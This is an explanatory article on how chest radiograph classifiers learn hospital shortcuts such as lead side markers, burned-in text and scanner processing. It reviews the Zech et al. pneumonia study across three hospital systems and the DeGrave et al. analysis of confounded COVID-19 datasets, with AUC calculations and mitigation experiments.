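# Removing hospital tokens and text markers from chest radiograph classifiers

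## Text, markers and scanner traces on a chest radiograph

A chest radiograph, or chest X-ray, is the most common X-ray examination in medicine. Doctors use it to look for pneumonia, fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and many other conditions. Since the late 2010s, researchers have trained neural networks on large archives of these images to detect the same findings. These networks are classifiers, which take an image and output a score between 0 and 1 for each finding.

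Some chest radiograph classifiers rely partly on features unrelated to the patient's lungs. The letters, typed words, borders and rendering of greys on a radiograph differ between hospitals. If one hospital also has more sick patients, a network can score well by recognising the hospital. Researchers have tried to prevent this by painting over the letters, removing everything except the lungs, standardising the images and changing the training. How well these methods can work depends on how much the image reveals about the hospital, including through features less noticeable than the letters.

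### From the X-ray beam to the image file

An X-ray tube sends a beam through the patient onto a flat detector. Bone appears white because it stops much of the beam, while healthy lungs appear dark because the air in them stops very little. For the routine examination, the American College of Radiology recommends two pictures of an upright patient, one taken from behind and one taken from the side with the left side of the chest against the detector. The view from behind is called posteroanterior (PA) because the beam enters the back and leaves through the front of the chest. The equipment is usually fixed in a dedicated room, with the tube about 180 cm from the detector.

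When a patient cannot stand, a radiographer (in the United States, a technologist) wheels a mobile machine to the bed, places the detector behind the patient's back and takes the image from the front, so the view is anteroposterior (AP). The X-ray tube may be as little as 40 inches (about 1 m) away, and the heart is farther from the detector than on a PA film, so the heart looks larger. Under the American College of Radiology's *ACR–SPR–STR Practice Parameter for the Performance of Portable (Mobile Unit) Chest Radiography*, portable films are for patients who are critically ill or unstable or cannot be moved safely, for newborns, and for checking the position of tubes and lines. A portable film is therefore evidence that the patient is ill, regardless of how the lungs look.

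Software processes the raw detector signal before anyone reads the image. *A Study of Why We Need to Reassess Full Reference Image Quality* (Breger, Biguri and colleagues, 2025) describes how the software converts the signal to shades of grey, then adjusts brightness and contrast, filters out noise and sharpens edges. The radiographer influences these steps by choosing a processing menu for the body part. Each manufacturer has its own software, and according to the 2020 review *Contemporary research in digital radiography*, imaging departments rarely change the default settings. The effects of a manufacturer's default processing can therefore appear in every image a department produces. Departments that do adjust the settings leave their own traces in the images. Breger and colleagues worked with two scanners of the same model at one Cambridge hospital trust, where the radiologists had chosen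 different processing for each.

Software also adds the black border. The part of the detector outside the beam would otherwise appear glaring white, so the program finds the edge of the exposed area and makes everything outside it black. *Best Practices in Digital Radiography* (Balać, DeMaio and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the American professional society for radiographers, advises leaving a thin white line inside the border as proof of where the beam ended. The presence of that line and the width of the border depend on the machine and local habit.

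Hospitals store the image in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, which combines the pixels with data fields describing the patient, the machine, the view and so on. A 12-bit detector system distinguishes 4,096 shades of grey, and a 14-bit system distinguishes 16,384. Researchers who publish a dataset often convert the files to PNG or JPEG, many of them with only 256 shades. They must choose which greys to keep, how far to shrink the images and how much to compress them, and they usually apply the same choices to the whole dataset. Properties such as the scanner's sharpening and the JPEG compression are acquisition traits, meaning that they come from the equipment, its settings or the later handling of the file, and not from the patient.

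### Letters, initials and typed words

A frontal chest radiograph still looks plausible when mirrored. The heart usually leans to the patient's left, but in a few people it lies on the right, so its position can't reliably show whether software has flipped the image by accident. The radiographer therefore adds a laterality marker, a letter or symbol that shows which side is which. Traditionally this is a small piece of lead placed in the beam before the exposure. It blocks the X-rays and leaves a bright letter near the edge of the image.

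Balać and colleagues recommend lead letters over typed ones because a lead letter becomes a permanent part of the image, while a typed one sits in an additional layer that can change or disappear in transmission. They also want each radiographer to have unique markers, partly for legal reasons. Initials serve that purpose, and some departments require them. A written policy at the University of Toledo, for example, provides for follow-up when staff leave no initials on the image. A marker that identifies a radiographer also identifies the employer. A hospital token is any marker whose style, position or wording is typical of one hospital and so identifies it.

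Radiographers follow the recommendations on side markers inconsistently. In *A clinical audit of anatomical side marker use*, Chung, Kumar and colleagues (2020) checked 421 radiographs of all body parts at an Australian children's hospital. They found metal markers alone on 20.4% and digital markers alone on 76.7%. None of the 56 portable images met the standard of a correct metal marker. The radiographers gave practical reasons, such as infection control, a screaming child, or a very small newborn. Results from one children's hospital can't be generalized to adult chest radiography, but they show that the kind of marker can depend on the ward and the patient's condition. Marker use also differs between hospitals, and in the earlier audits that Chung and colleagues reviewed, the share of images with no marker ranged from 1% to 40.8%.

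Radiographers also type text on images, such as "AP PORTABLE", "SUPINE" or the time. A hospital's viewing software may keep this text in a separate layer, but exporting the image can merge the layer into the picture, and some machines write the text directly into the pixels from the start. Text that is part of the pixels is called burned-in text, and it can't be switched off.

Researchers cannot reliably identify images with writing on them from the DICOM data fields alone. DICOM's *Information Object Definitions* (2026) defines the field "Burned In Annotation" as recording whether an image contains enough writing to identify the patient and the date. An image with "AP PORTABLE" in the corner can therefore correctly carry the value NO. If the field is missing, the image may or may not contain such identifying writing.

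If the markers are removed from the pixels, the side has to come from the data fields, which may not record it properly. Filice and Frantz (2019), in *Effectiveness of Deep Learning Algorithms to Determine Laterality in Radiographs*, report that up to half of the roughly 500,000 radiographs their practice takes each year lack a properly encoded side. When they trained networks to tell left from right on limb X-rays, they had to use the lead letter on the image as the ground truth.

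### Why a network picks up the marker

Most classifiers in this field are convolutional networks. These networks slide many small filters over the image, each responding to a local pattern such as an edge or a bright spot. Later layers combine these responses into larger patterns, and a final layer weights and sums them to produce a score. Training sets the millions of numbers that make up the filters and weights.

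Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used a typical recipe for their classifiers, which they tested across three hospital systems. They took a standard network already trained on everyday photographs, shrank every radiograph to 224 × 224 pixels, and trained further on images labelled for disease. Training compares the network's score *p* with the label *y*, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent, by means of the cross-entropy loss:

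loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

The loss is large for a confident wrong score and almost zero for a confident right one. After each batch of images, the program slightly adjusts all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The formula doesn't refer to lungs, so using any pattern in the image that correlates with the label will lower the loss.

Two hypothetical hospitals each contribute 1,000 images to a training set. Hospital A has a large intensive care unit, Hospital B mostly sees outpatients, and each uses its own style of lead letter.

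| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 360 | 640 | 1,000 | 36% |
| Hospital B | 40 | 960 | 1,000 | 4% |
| Both | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 | 20% |

A network that has learned nothing about the images minimizes its loss by giving every image a score of 0.20, the overall share of pneumonia. Its average loss is then 0.500 (with natural logarithms). That score is too low by 0.16 on average for Hospital A's images and too high by 0.16 for Hospital B's. Training corrects in proportion to the error. A filter that responds to Hospital A's letter is active on the images whose scores are too low on average, so its weight grows until the network gives 0.36 to images with A's letter and 0.04 to images with B's. The loss is then 0.411, although the network has used no information from the lungs.

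The letter here is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. It predicts pneumonia because of confounding. The hospital is linked to both the marker and the rate of pneumonia, so the marker and pneumonia are correlated although neither causes the other. If both hospitals had pneumonia in 20% of their images, the letter would not help predict pneumonia and the loss would stay at 0.500. In worst-case confounding, as in several early COVID-19 datasets, all the positive images come from one source and all the negative ones from another, so the source alone predicts the label perfectly.

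A real network also receives the lungs as input and will use both, but the marker has advantages as a feature to learn. It is bright and sharply outlined and tends to appear in the same few places, whereas early pneumonia can be a faint haze. Shrinking the image increases these advantages. Zech and colleagues warn that the low resolution removes valuable findings and can push a network towards confounding features. Lead letters stay fairly legible even so. At 256 × 256 pixels, Filice and Frantz's network correctly identified two partly visible markers that the researchers had set aside as unreadable.

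Some shortcuts work in most hospitals. For example, doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a classifier may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It would then miss the untreated patients who most need the diagnosis.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of test

The usual measure of a classifier is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In 54% of such pairs, the positive image comes from Hospital A and the negative one from Hospital B, and the network that reads only the letters ranks them correctly. In another 42%, both images come from the same hospital and tie. The network's AUC is therefore 0.54 + 0.42/2 = 0.75, which could be mistaken for modest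 diagnostic skill, even though its AUC within either hospital is 0.5.

To act on a score, a hospital needs an operating threshold, the score above which the model reports a finding. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. With a threshold of 0.20, the letter-reading network flags everyone at Hospital A and no one at Hospital B, for a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60%. Lowering the threshold generally catches more disease but causes more false alarms. Zech and colleagues, who had screening in mind, set theirs to reach 95% sensitivity. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can keep its AUC at a new hospital and still miss more patients there if all its scores are lower and the threshold is unchanged.

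An internal test uses new images from the hospitals that supplied the training data, while an external test uses images from other hospitals. The letter-reading network would score 0.75 again on any internal test with the same mix of patients, because the letters would be as predictive as they were in training. At a third hospital with its own letter, which the network could not use for prediction, the score would drop to 0.5. The generalization gap is internal performance minus external performance, here 0.25.

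A gap between internal and external results does not prove that a model uses shortcuts, because the new hospital may have milder cases or label its images by different rules. External results can even be better than internal ones, for instance when the training hospitals' labels are full of errors and a physician has picked clear cases for the external set. A model that relies on shortcuts can also show only a small gap, since some shortcuts, such as chest tubes, are present at the new hospital too.

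### The public datasets

Much of the research draws on the same few collections. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, describe the first four of these:

- NIH ChestX-ray14 has 112,120 frontal images from the US National Institutes of Health's own hospital in Maryland, with labels for fourteen findings.
- CheXpert comes from Stanford's hospital in California and covers 65,240 patients, also with fourteen labels.
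- MIMIC-CXR covers 65,379 patients of a Boston hospital and uses the same labelling software as CheXpert.
- PadChest comes from a hospital in Spain, covers more than 67,000 patients, and has the most hand-labelled data of the four.
- The GitHub COVID collection, which researchers started early in the pandemic, gathers images of COVID-19 and other lung infections from journal articles and websites, so its pictures have passed through many hands.

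Software extracted most of the labels in the four hospital datasets from radiologists' written reports, with some errors. Dack and Dai used NIH and PadChest images in PNG format and CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR images in JPEG, in several sizes. Before training, they converted all the images to the same format, size and compression setting, because a network could otherwise have easily distinguished the datasets. They found markers and other man-made objects most often in the top two corners of the images.

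## A pneumonia classifier that recognised three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had checked whether a radiology network still works at a hospital that supplied none of its training images. They chose pneumonia as the test case and gathered 158,323 frontal radiographs from the NIH archive, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care.

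| | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 112,120 | 42,396 | 3,807 |
| Patients | 30,805 | 12,904 | 3,683 |
| Mean age (years) | 46.9 | 63.2 | 49.6 |
| Images with a pneumonia label | 1,353 (1.2%) | 14,515 (34.2%) | 39 (1.0%) |

An image from Mount Sinai was almost thirty times as likely to carry a pneumonia label as one from NIH. The difference came from which patients went to each hospital and how each dataset was labelled, and it made the hospital a very good predictor of the label.

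### Internal and external results

The team trained the same network, a 121-layer design called DenseNet-121, on NIH images alone, on Mount Sinai images alone, and on both together. They put 70% of the patients at each hospital into training, 10% into tuning and 20% into testing, so that no patient appeared in two groups. All the Indiana images served as an external test. The AUCs for pneumonia were:

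| Training images | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 (internal) | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 (internal) | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 (internal) | 0.815 |

The NIH model scored 0.055 lower at Mount Sinai than at its own hospital, and the Mount Sinai model scored 0.085 lower at NIH. Both drops were statistically significant (*P* < 0.001). The two models' smaller drops at Indiana could easily be due to chance. The pooled model had the largest drop, 0.116, from 0.931 on new images from its two training hospitals to 0.815 at Indiana (*P* = 0.001).

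The model that scored 0.931 on the combined test scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part and 0.733 on the NIH part. The single-hospital models had scored 0.802 and 0.750, so pooling had hardly improved the model's ability to tell sick from healthy patients within a hospital. Something other than the diagnosis must have raised the combined score.

### What the hospital alone is worth

After outside reviewers had read the analysis, Zech and colleagues added a trivial baseline that ignored the image and predicted the average pneumonia rate of the hospital it came from. On the combined NIH and Mount Sinai test set, this baseline reached an AUC of 0.861 (95% interval 0.855–0.866), higher than any single-hospital model achieved on its own hospital's images.

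The pair-counting that gave the hypothetical letter-reading network its 0.75 explains this result too. Let *p* be the share of all positive images that come from Mount Sinai, and *q* the share of all negative images that come from there. With probability *p*(1 − *q*), a random pair has its positive from Mount Sinai and its negative from NIH, and the trivial ranking is right. With probability (1 − *p*)*q* it is the other way round, and the ranking is wrong. All other pairs are ties and count half. Therefore

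AUC = *p*(1 − *q*) + ½[*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)] = ½ + (*p* − *q*)/2

Muschelli (2019) proved in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* that the AUC of any yes/no test is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. The same formula follows when the test is whether an image is from Mount Sinai, with a sensitivity of *p* and a specificity of 1 − *q*.

Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 positives, so *p* = 0.915. It supplied 27,881 of the 138,648 negatives, so *q* = 0.201. The formula gives 0.857. Most of the difference from the measured 0.861 probably comes from the random split. The team's reported accuracy, sensitivity and specificity for the Mount Sinai test images imply that about 36% of them were positive, slightly more than in the full Mount Sinai set.

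The same calculation nearly reproduces the pooled model's score if we assume that a network always scores Mount Sinai images above NIH images and ranks images within each hospital as well as the pooled model did.

| Positive image from | Negative image from | Share of pairs | Ranked correctly, hospital only | Ranked correctly, hospital plus image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | 100% | 100% |
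| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.4% | 50% (ties) | 80.5% |
| NIH | NIH | 6.8% | 50% (ties) | 73.3% |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |
| All pairs | | 100% | 85.7% | 92.9% |

The last figure corresponds to an AUC of 0.929, close to the measured 0.931. Sorting by hospital could therefore explain the jump from about 0.8 to 0.93 without the network getting any better at detecting pneumonia in the lungs, though the match doesn't prove that it sorted the hospitals so strictly.

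Janes, Longton and Pepe (2009) had already shown, in *Accommodating covariates in receiver operating characteristic analysis*, that pooling data across study centres overstates a test's accuracy when one centre has both higher test values and a larger share of the cases. They instead compare each case only with controls from the same centre, then average over the cases. For the pooled pneumonia model, that average is 0.915 × 0.805 + 0.085 × 0.733, or about 0.80.

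The adjusted internal score is no better than the 0.815 at Indiana, which suggests that 0.931 overstated the model's diagnostic skill and that the model lost little of its actual skill at Indiana. Its 0.815 was the best Indiana result of the three models, although the intervals overlap too much to call it a real improvement.

A mixed test set can also inflate the score of a model trained at only one hospital. The Mount Sinai model scored 0.862 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test set, higher than its score at either hospital alone, although its training data included no NIH images. It may have given higher pneumonia scores to images of bedridden patients, who were common at Mount Sinai.

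The inflation matters in practice because the combined test understated the false alarm rate at each hospital. When the threshold was reset on each test set to keep sensitivity at about 95%, the pooled model gave a false alarm to 29% of patients without pneumonia on the combined test, compared with 55% at Mount Sinai alone and 77% at each of NIH and Indiana. The same score also corresponded to different risks at different hospitals. The calibration slope, which should be near 1 if predicted and actual risk rise together, was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai model on NIH images and 10.4 for the NIH model on Mount Sinai images.

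### How much of the image reveals the hospital

A network can exploit the hospital only if it can recognise it. To test this, the team trained another network to identify the hospital system instead of the disease. It correctly placed 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai (99.98%) and 737 of 771 from Indiana (95.59%). The network had far fewer Indiana images to learn from, which may explain the lower figure.

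To find which parts of an image indicated the hospital, Zech and colleagues used the network's last convolutional layer, which divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid. The network normally averages over the grid before making a prediction. The team instead calculated the probability of each hospital separately for every region in 100 NIH radiographs. On average, the predicted probability of NIH was at least 95% in 35.7 of the 49 regions, and the count per image ranged from 21 to 49.

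The corners of the radiographs contributed most to identifying the hospital system. Heatmaps of individual images highlighted the metal laterality marker, which was often a hospital token. Zech and colleagues concluded that the marker made identification trivial but that the network didn't need it, and they suspected that the network could also use differences in image acquisition, processing or compression.

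The grid is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because each region in the last layer draws on a much wider area of the original image. Every convolution mixes neighbouring pixels, a blurring that John Zech mentioned in a 2018 blog post, *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?*. A region in the middle of the lung may therefore carry some information from a marker near the edge. Removing the marker and retraining is a cleaner test. Dack and Dai still reached 99.28% on four datasets after cropping to the lungs and blacking out the top corners.

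A network can also recognise a source without using it in a diagnosis. The blog post offers some evidence of use, with heatmaps from a network trained on NIH images to detect disease. For one patient with an enlarged heart, the heart raised the score, but so did the word "PORTABLE" and the letter L. For another, the area around the marker of a fixed machine lowered it. One image with signs of pneumonia in the right lung scored 5%, which put it in the top 2.5% of the dataset. The largest contributions came from the lower edges of the frame, while two of the most suspicious parts of the lung counted against pneumonia. These few hand-picked images show that a network trained on data from only one hospital can still find shortcuts, but they can't show how often this happens.

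### Two departments in the same hospital

The team used Mount Sinai's records to look for such shortcuts within one hospital. They trained a network to tell portable radiographs taken on the inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department. It classified all 5,805 ward images and 449 emergency images correctly. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

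The researchers found the explanation only afterwards, when they looked through the images. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images with inverted greys, so air appeared white, and these images also carried distinctive text marking the side of the body and portable use. A person would notice an inverted radiograph at once, but nobody had thought to check for inversion before training.

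Recognising the department perfectly would help very little in predicting pneumonia here, though. The formula for ranking by source gives an AUC of only about 0.51 for these two departments, because their pneumonia rates are fairly close and the wards supplied more than nine tenths of the images, both with and without pneumonia. A network that can identify the source accurately could exploit it, but how much it would gain depends on the difference *p* − *q*. The gain would be larger if one department took only intensive care patients.

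### Changing the pneumonia rates on purpose

NIH and Mount Sinai differ in much more than their pneumonia rates. To isolate the effect of those rates, Zech and colleagues built five cohorts with 10,000 patients from each hospital and pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. They varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals, and kept the rates equal for men and women. If the network uses the hospital to predict pneumonia, its internal score should rise as the division becomes more unequal.

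*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), the preprint of the study, gives the results for each cohort. The hospital-only column below comes from the formula.

| Cohort | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Hospital-only AUC | Internal AUC | AUC at Indiana (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
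| Mount Sinai Severe | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.758 | 0.899 | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |
| Mount Sinai Mild | 9% | 1% | 0.711 | 0.860 | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
| Balanced | 5% | 5% | 0.500 | 0.739 | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
| NIH Mild | 1% | 9% | 0.711 | 0.807 | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| NIH Severe | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.758 | 0.849 | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |

In the balanced cohort, knowing the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the internal and external AUCs were practically the same (*P* = 0.88). When pneumonia prevalence was set to 9% at Mount Sinai and 1% at the other hospital, the internal AUC rose from 0.739 to 0.860, while the external AUC, measured at Indiana, was 0.650. With nearly all the cases at Mount Sinai, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and exceeded the external AUC by 0.258.

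The most convincing part of the experiment is that reversing the imbalance had the same effect. Shifting the cases to NIH raised the internal score to 0.807 in the mild cohort and 0.849 in the severe one, which were 0.104 and 0.166 above the Indiana scores. If Mount Sinai's pneumonias were merely more obvious, the shift should have made the internal task harder.

The sizes of the scores also fit this explanation. A network that separated the hospitals perfectly, and ranked patients within each hospital as well as the balanced model ranked its whole test set, would score about 0.83 in the mild cohorts and 0.87 in the severe ones. The actual scores were somewhat higher in the Mount Sinai cohorts and somewhat lower in the NIH cohorts, as would be expected if pneumonia was easier to rank at Mount Sinai, which the single-hospital models suggest.

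The experiment firmly establishes that confounding inflates internal results, but it leaves uncertain whether confounding also worsens performance at a new hospital, and by how much. The Indiana scores are lower when the cohort is imbalanced in either direction, but their intervals overlap heavily. The reported tests compare each model's internal score with its external one, not the five Indiana scores with each other. All five models were tested on the same Indiana images, so a paired comparison might have detected a difference despite the overlap.

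### Labels, patients and the 39 cases

That uncertainty arises mainly because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images. Each one makes up 2.6% of the positives, and even the pooled model's score there has an interval from 0.745 to 0.885. The team also couldn't set the sensitivity to exactly 95%, so they used 38 of 39. The single-hospital models showed no significant drop at Indiana, but the test may have been too small to detect one.

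Mount Sinai's 34.2% pneumonia rate depends partly on how its images were labelled. The images came without labels, so Zech and colleagues labelled 405 written reports by hand and trained a program to label the rest. They counted an image as positive if the radiologist explicitly raised pneumonia as a possibility, a more liberal rule than at NIH or Indiana. In a check on 122 reports, the program caught 34 of 41 positives and wrongly flagged 7 of 81 negatives. The hand-labelled rate in that sample was also 34%, which suggests that the high figure reflects the patients and the labelling rule rather than the program's mistakes.

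A network that recognises Mount Sinai's radiographs may therefore have learned partly how the hospital's radiologists write and how the researchers labelled their reports, neither of which would help a doctor in Indiana diagnose pneumonia.

The patients also differed. Of the Mount Sinai images with recorded equipment, 80% were portable, whereas every Indiana image came from an outpatient. The classifier may therefore have identified the hospital partly from the patients' position, age or health, rather than entirely from the scanner or the marker. Zech and colleagues lacked the clinical details to separate these influences.

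Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, tested seven network designs across four public datasets. They used only PA images, which excludes the usual portable bedside film. A larger network from the same family as the 2018 one, trained on the Spanish PadChest images, had an average AUC of 0.944 on new images from the same hospital, but 0.814 on NIH images, 0.646 on CheXpert and 0.578 on MIMIC-CXR. Portable films can't explain these drops, though differences in labelling could account for part of them.

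Yasaka and Abe (2018) suggested in *Deep learning and artificial intelligence in radiology*, a commentary published the same month as the 2018 study, that training on images from varied settings might help, but they said this still had to be proven. Adding a second hospital brings new images, but it also creates a new shortcut if the hospitals have different disease rates, as the pooled pneumonia model had already shown. Compton and Zhang (2023) later found in *When More is Less* that adding a second hospital lowered accuracy for the worst-served group in 43% of the settings they tried.

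## COVID-19 classifiers whose positive and negative images came from different sources

NIH and Mount Sinai both had patients with and without pneumonia, so a network that recognised the hospital could still be wrong about the patient. In many early COVID-19 datasets, the source alone determined the label, because developers had few images of the new disease and took the positives from one collection and the negatives from an older archive. With this worst-case confounding, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0 in the formula for ranking by source, which gives an AUC of 1.

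DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found this design, or something very close to it, in six studies that had reported high performance (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021). They built similar datasets, trained similar networks and examined what the networks had learned. DeGrave's doctoral dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), reports the full study, including experiments on repairing the classifiers.

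### Three datasets

| | Source of the negatives | Source of the positives | What the two sources share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | NIH archive, 112,120 images | GitHub COVID collection, 408 images | Almost nothing |
| Dataset II | PadChest, 96,270 images | BIMCV-COVID-19+, 1,596 images | Region and research team |
| Dataset III | BIMCV-COVID-19−, 3,086 images | BIMCV-COVID-19+, 1,596 images | Hospitals and time period |

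Dataset I follows the common practice of taking positive and negative images from different collections. Collection and label are almost completely confounded. Although 96 of the 408 GitHub images have no COVID-19 label, ranking the images by collection alone would still give an AUC of 0.9996.

The team intended Dataset II to be less confounded. BIMCV-COVID-19+ comes from the regional hospital system in Valencia, Spain, which includes the PadChest hospital, and the same researchers published both collections. But PadChest covers a single hospital in earlier years, while the COVID-19 images come from several hospitals, so the confounding was still worst-case.

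For Dataset III, the team replaced PadChest with negative images from the same hospitals and months as the positive ones, so a given scanner or style of marker should occur with both labels. All three datasets exclude side views and images of patients lying down.

### Half the performance lost at other hospitals

The main network was a DenseNet-121, the design that Zech and colleagues had used for pneumonia. The team trained it five times per dataset, with a different random split each time. Networks trained on Dataset I had an average AUC of 0.992 on new images from that dataset and 0.76 on Dataset II. For networks trained on Dataset II, the AUC fell from 0.995 on that dataset to 0.70 on Dataset I.

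The AUC of the Dataset I networks fell by less than a quarter, from 0.992 internally to 0.76 externally. DeGrave and colleagues write that these networks lost half of their predictive performance, which makes sense if one counts from 0.5, the AUC for guessing. The margin above guessing fell from 0.492 to 0.26, a loss of 47%. For the Dataset II networks, it fell from 0.495 to 0.20, a loss of 60%. A news article from the University of Washington's Allen School says that accuracy fell by half, which is easy to misread because the AUC is not the share of correct diagnoses.

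The team also tested whether something other than shortcuts explained the gap between internal and external performance. The choice of network made little difference. Six other networks, three of them designed for COVID-19, had internal AUCs between 0.95 and 1.00 and external AUCs between 0.57 and 0.80. Simpler models, which some researchers had expected to be less prone to shortcuts, did not narrow the gap either.

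Different labelling rules might also have lowered the external AUC. Images in journal articles usually show visible disease, whereas the Spanish collection included anyone with a positive laboratory test. The team therefore retrained on Dataset II and counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had also noted signs of COVID-19. The external AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.74, within the variation between runs, and the internal AUC was still 0.97. Labelling may therefore explain a little of the gap between internal and external AUC, but not most of it.

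### Saliency maps and redrawn radiographs

The team then looked for the features behind the high internal scores. A saliency map colours each pixel by its influence on the network's output. DeGrave and colleagues used a method called Expected Gradients, which calculates the influence of pixel *i* as

influence of *i* = average of (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*

Here *x* is the radiograph, *x′* is a reference radiograph without COVID-19, and *f* is the network's output. The program blends the reference gradually into the radiograph and averages over many blends and many references. A pixel therefore scores high if it differs from the references and changing it slightly would change the output.

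The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, arrows drawn on figures in journal articles, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Developers of several earlier COVID-19 classifiers had also published saliency maps, but only for one to three images each, and had noticed no shortcuts.

A saliency map shows where a network is sensitive, but not which property of that region matters. For that, the team trained a CycleGAN, a system that learns to redraw positive images as negative ones and the reverse. It consists of two redrawing networks, *G* and *F*, and two judging networks that try to tell redrawn images from real ones. Training rewards *G* and *F* for fooling the judges. It also penalizes the difference between an image and its double redrawing:

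cycle loss = average of |*F*(*G*(*x*)) − *x*| + average of |*G*(*F*(*y*)) − *y*|

where *x* is a negative image and *y* a positive one. Because the penalty grows when the original can't be recovered, the redrawn image stays close to the original except in features that help to distinguish the two collections.

The CycleGAN made the lungs whiter or darker, as real disease would. It also added and removed markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders. Its discriminators were new networks, separate from the original classifiers, so these changes show how the collections differ but not necessarily what the classifiers use. To test this, the team gave the redrawn images to the original classifiers. The AUC fell from above 0.99 to 0.14 for Dataset I and 0.11 for Dataset II, which means that the classifiers mostly assigned the label each image had been redrawn to match.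 The redrawing had therefore changed most of the features they relied on. Because it changed the lungs and the markers together, the result can't show how much each contributed.

The shoulders also differed in position between the collections, tending to reach the upper border in positive images and sitting slightly lower in negative images.

### Swapping the markers

To test the markers separately, the team swapped the patches containing the laterality markers between one positive and one negative radiograph. They measured the output in log odds, log[*s*/(1 − *s*)], where *s* is the network's score.

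| Image | Log odds before | Log odds after | Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | −5.63 | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Negative, with the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | +13.85 | 0.0001% | 49.8% |

Adding 13.85 to the log odds multiplies the odds by e^13.85, or about a million. The network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image were about one to a million before the swap and practically even after it. The odds for the positive image changed less, falling by a factor of about 280. At 79 to 1, they still amounted to a confident diagnosis, so the network must have used other evidence, whether from the lungs or from other shortcuts.

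Pasting any patch into an image might change a network's output, so the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. They calculated *P* as (*r* + 1)/(1,000 + 1), where *r* is the number of random swaps with a larger effect than the marker. *P* was 0.001 for the positive image, where no random patch lowered the output as much as the marker did, and 0.005 for the negative image, where four random patches raised the output more than the marker did.

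Two images are too few to represent a dataset, so the team repeated the swap on 20 randomly chosen radiographs with markers. In all 20, the marker changed the output more than random patches did on average (*P* < 0.0001). This is strong evidence that the network used the markers, but measuring how much of its overall accuracy depended on them would require adding markers to many more images.

The shoulders had a similar effect. When the team copied the shoulders of one negative image into its top corners, the log odds rose from −11.24 to −4.77. This made the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than 600 times higher, although the score remained below 1%. The team got similar results in a random sample of 20 images.

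### Augmentation, cropping and better-matched data

The dissertation describes three attempts to improve the networks' performance on external images. One was data augmentation, or training on randomly altered copies of the images. The team flipped half of the images and rotated them by up to 30 degrees. The external AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 for networks trained on Dataset I (*P* = 0.22) and fell from 0.70 to 0.69 for those trained on Dataset II (*P* = 1.00), but neither change was significant. Averaging the outputs of 20 networks trained this way did not significantly improve performance either. Flipping and rotating an image do not remove its marker, whose style still indicates the source.

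To remove the text near the edges, the team cropped every radiograph to its central 75% and retrained the networks. The external AUC did not improve significantly for either dataset (*P* = 0.46 and 0.60). A large improvement is therefore unlikely, but the test could have missed a small one because it used only five networks per condition and the scores of the uncropped networks varied by 0.04 to 0.05 between runs.

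The third attempt was to train on Dataset III, in which positives and negatives came from the same hospitals and period. These networks reached an AUC of 0.80 on Dataset I, compared with 0.70 for the networks trained on Dataset II (*P* = 0.016). With five training runs per dataset, that *P* value corresponds to the Dataset III network being better in 24 of the 25 possible pairings. Dataset III had about a twentieth as many images as Dataset II, and all the positives came from the same collection as before. Replacing more than 96,000 poorly matched negatives with about 3,000 well-matched ones increased the AUC's margin over chance (0.5) by half.

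The internal AUC for Dataset III was only 0.79, so the generalization gap had nearly disappeared. A developer comparing internal scores would have chosen the worse classifier, the network with 0.995. DeGrave also compared saliency maps for 21 images and judged that in 19 of them the Dataset III network relied more on the lungs and less on likely shortcuts. In the other two, it gave more weight to a gas bubble in the stomach and to a medical device.

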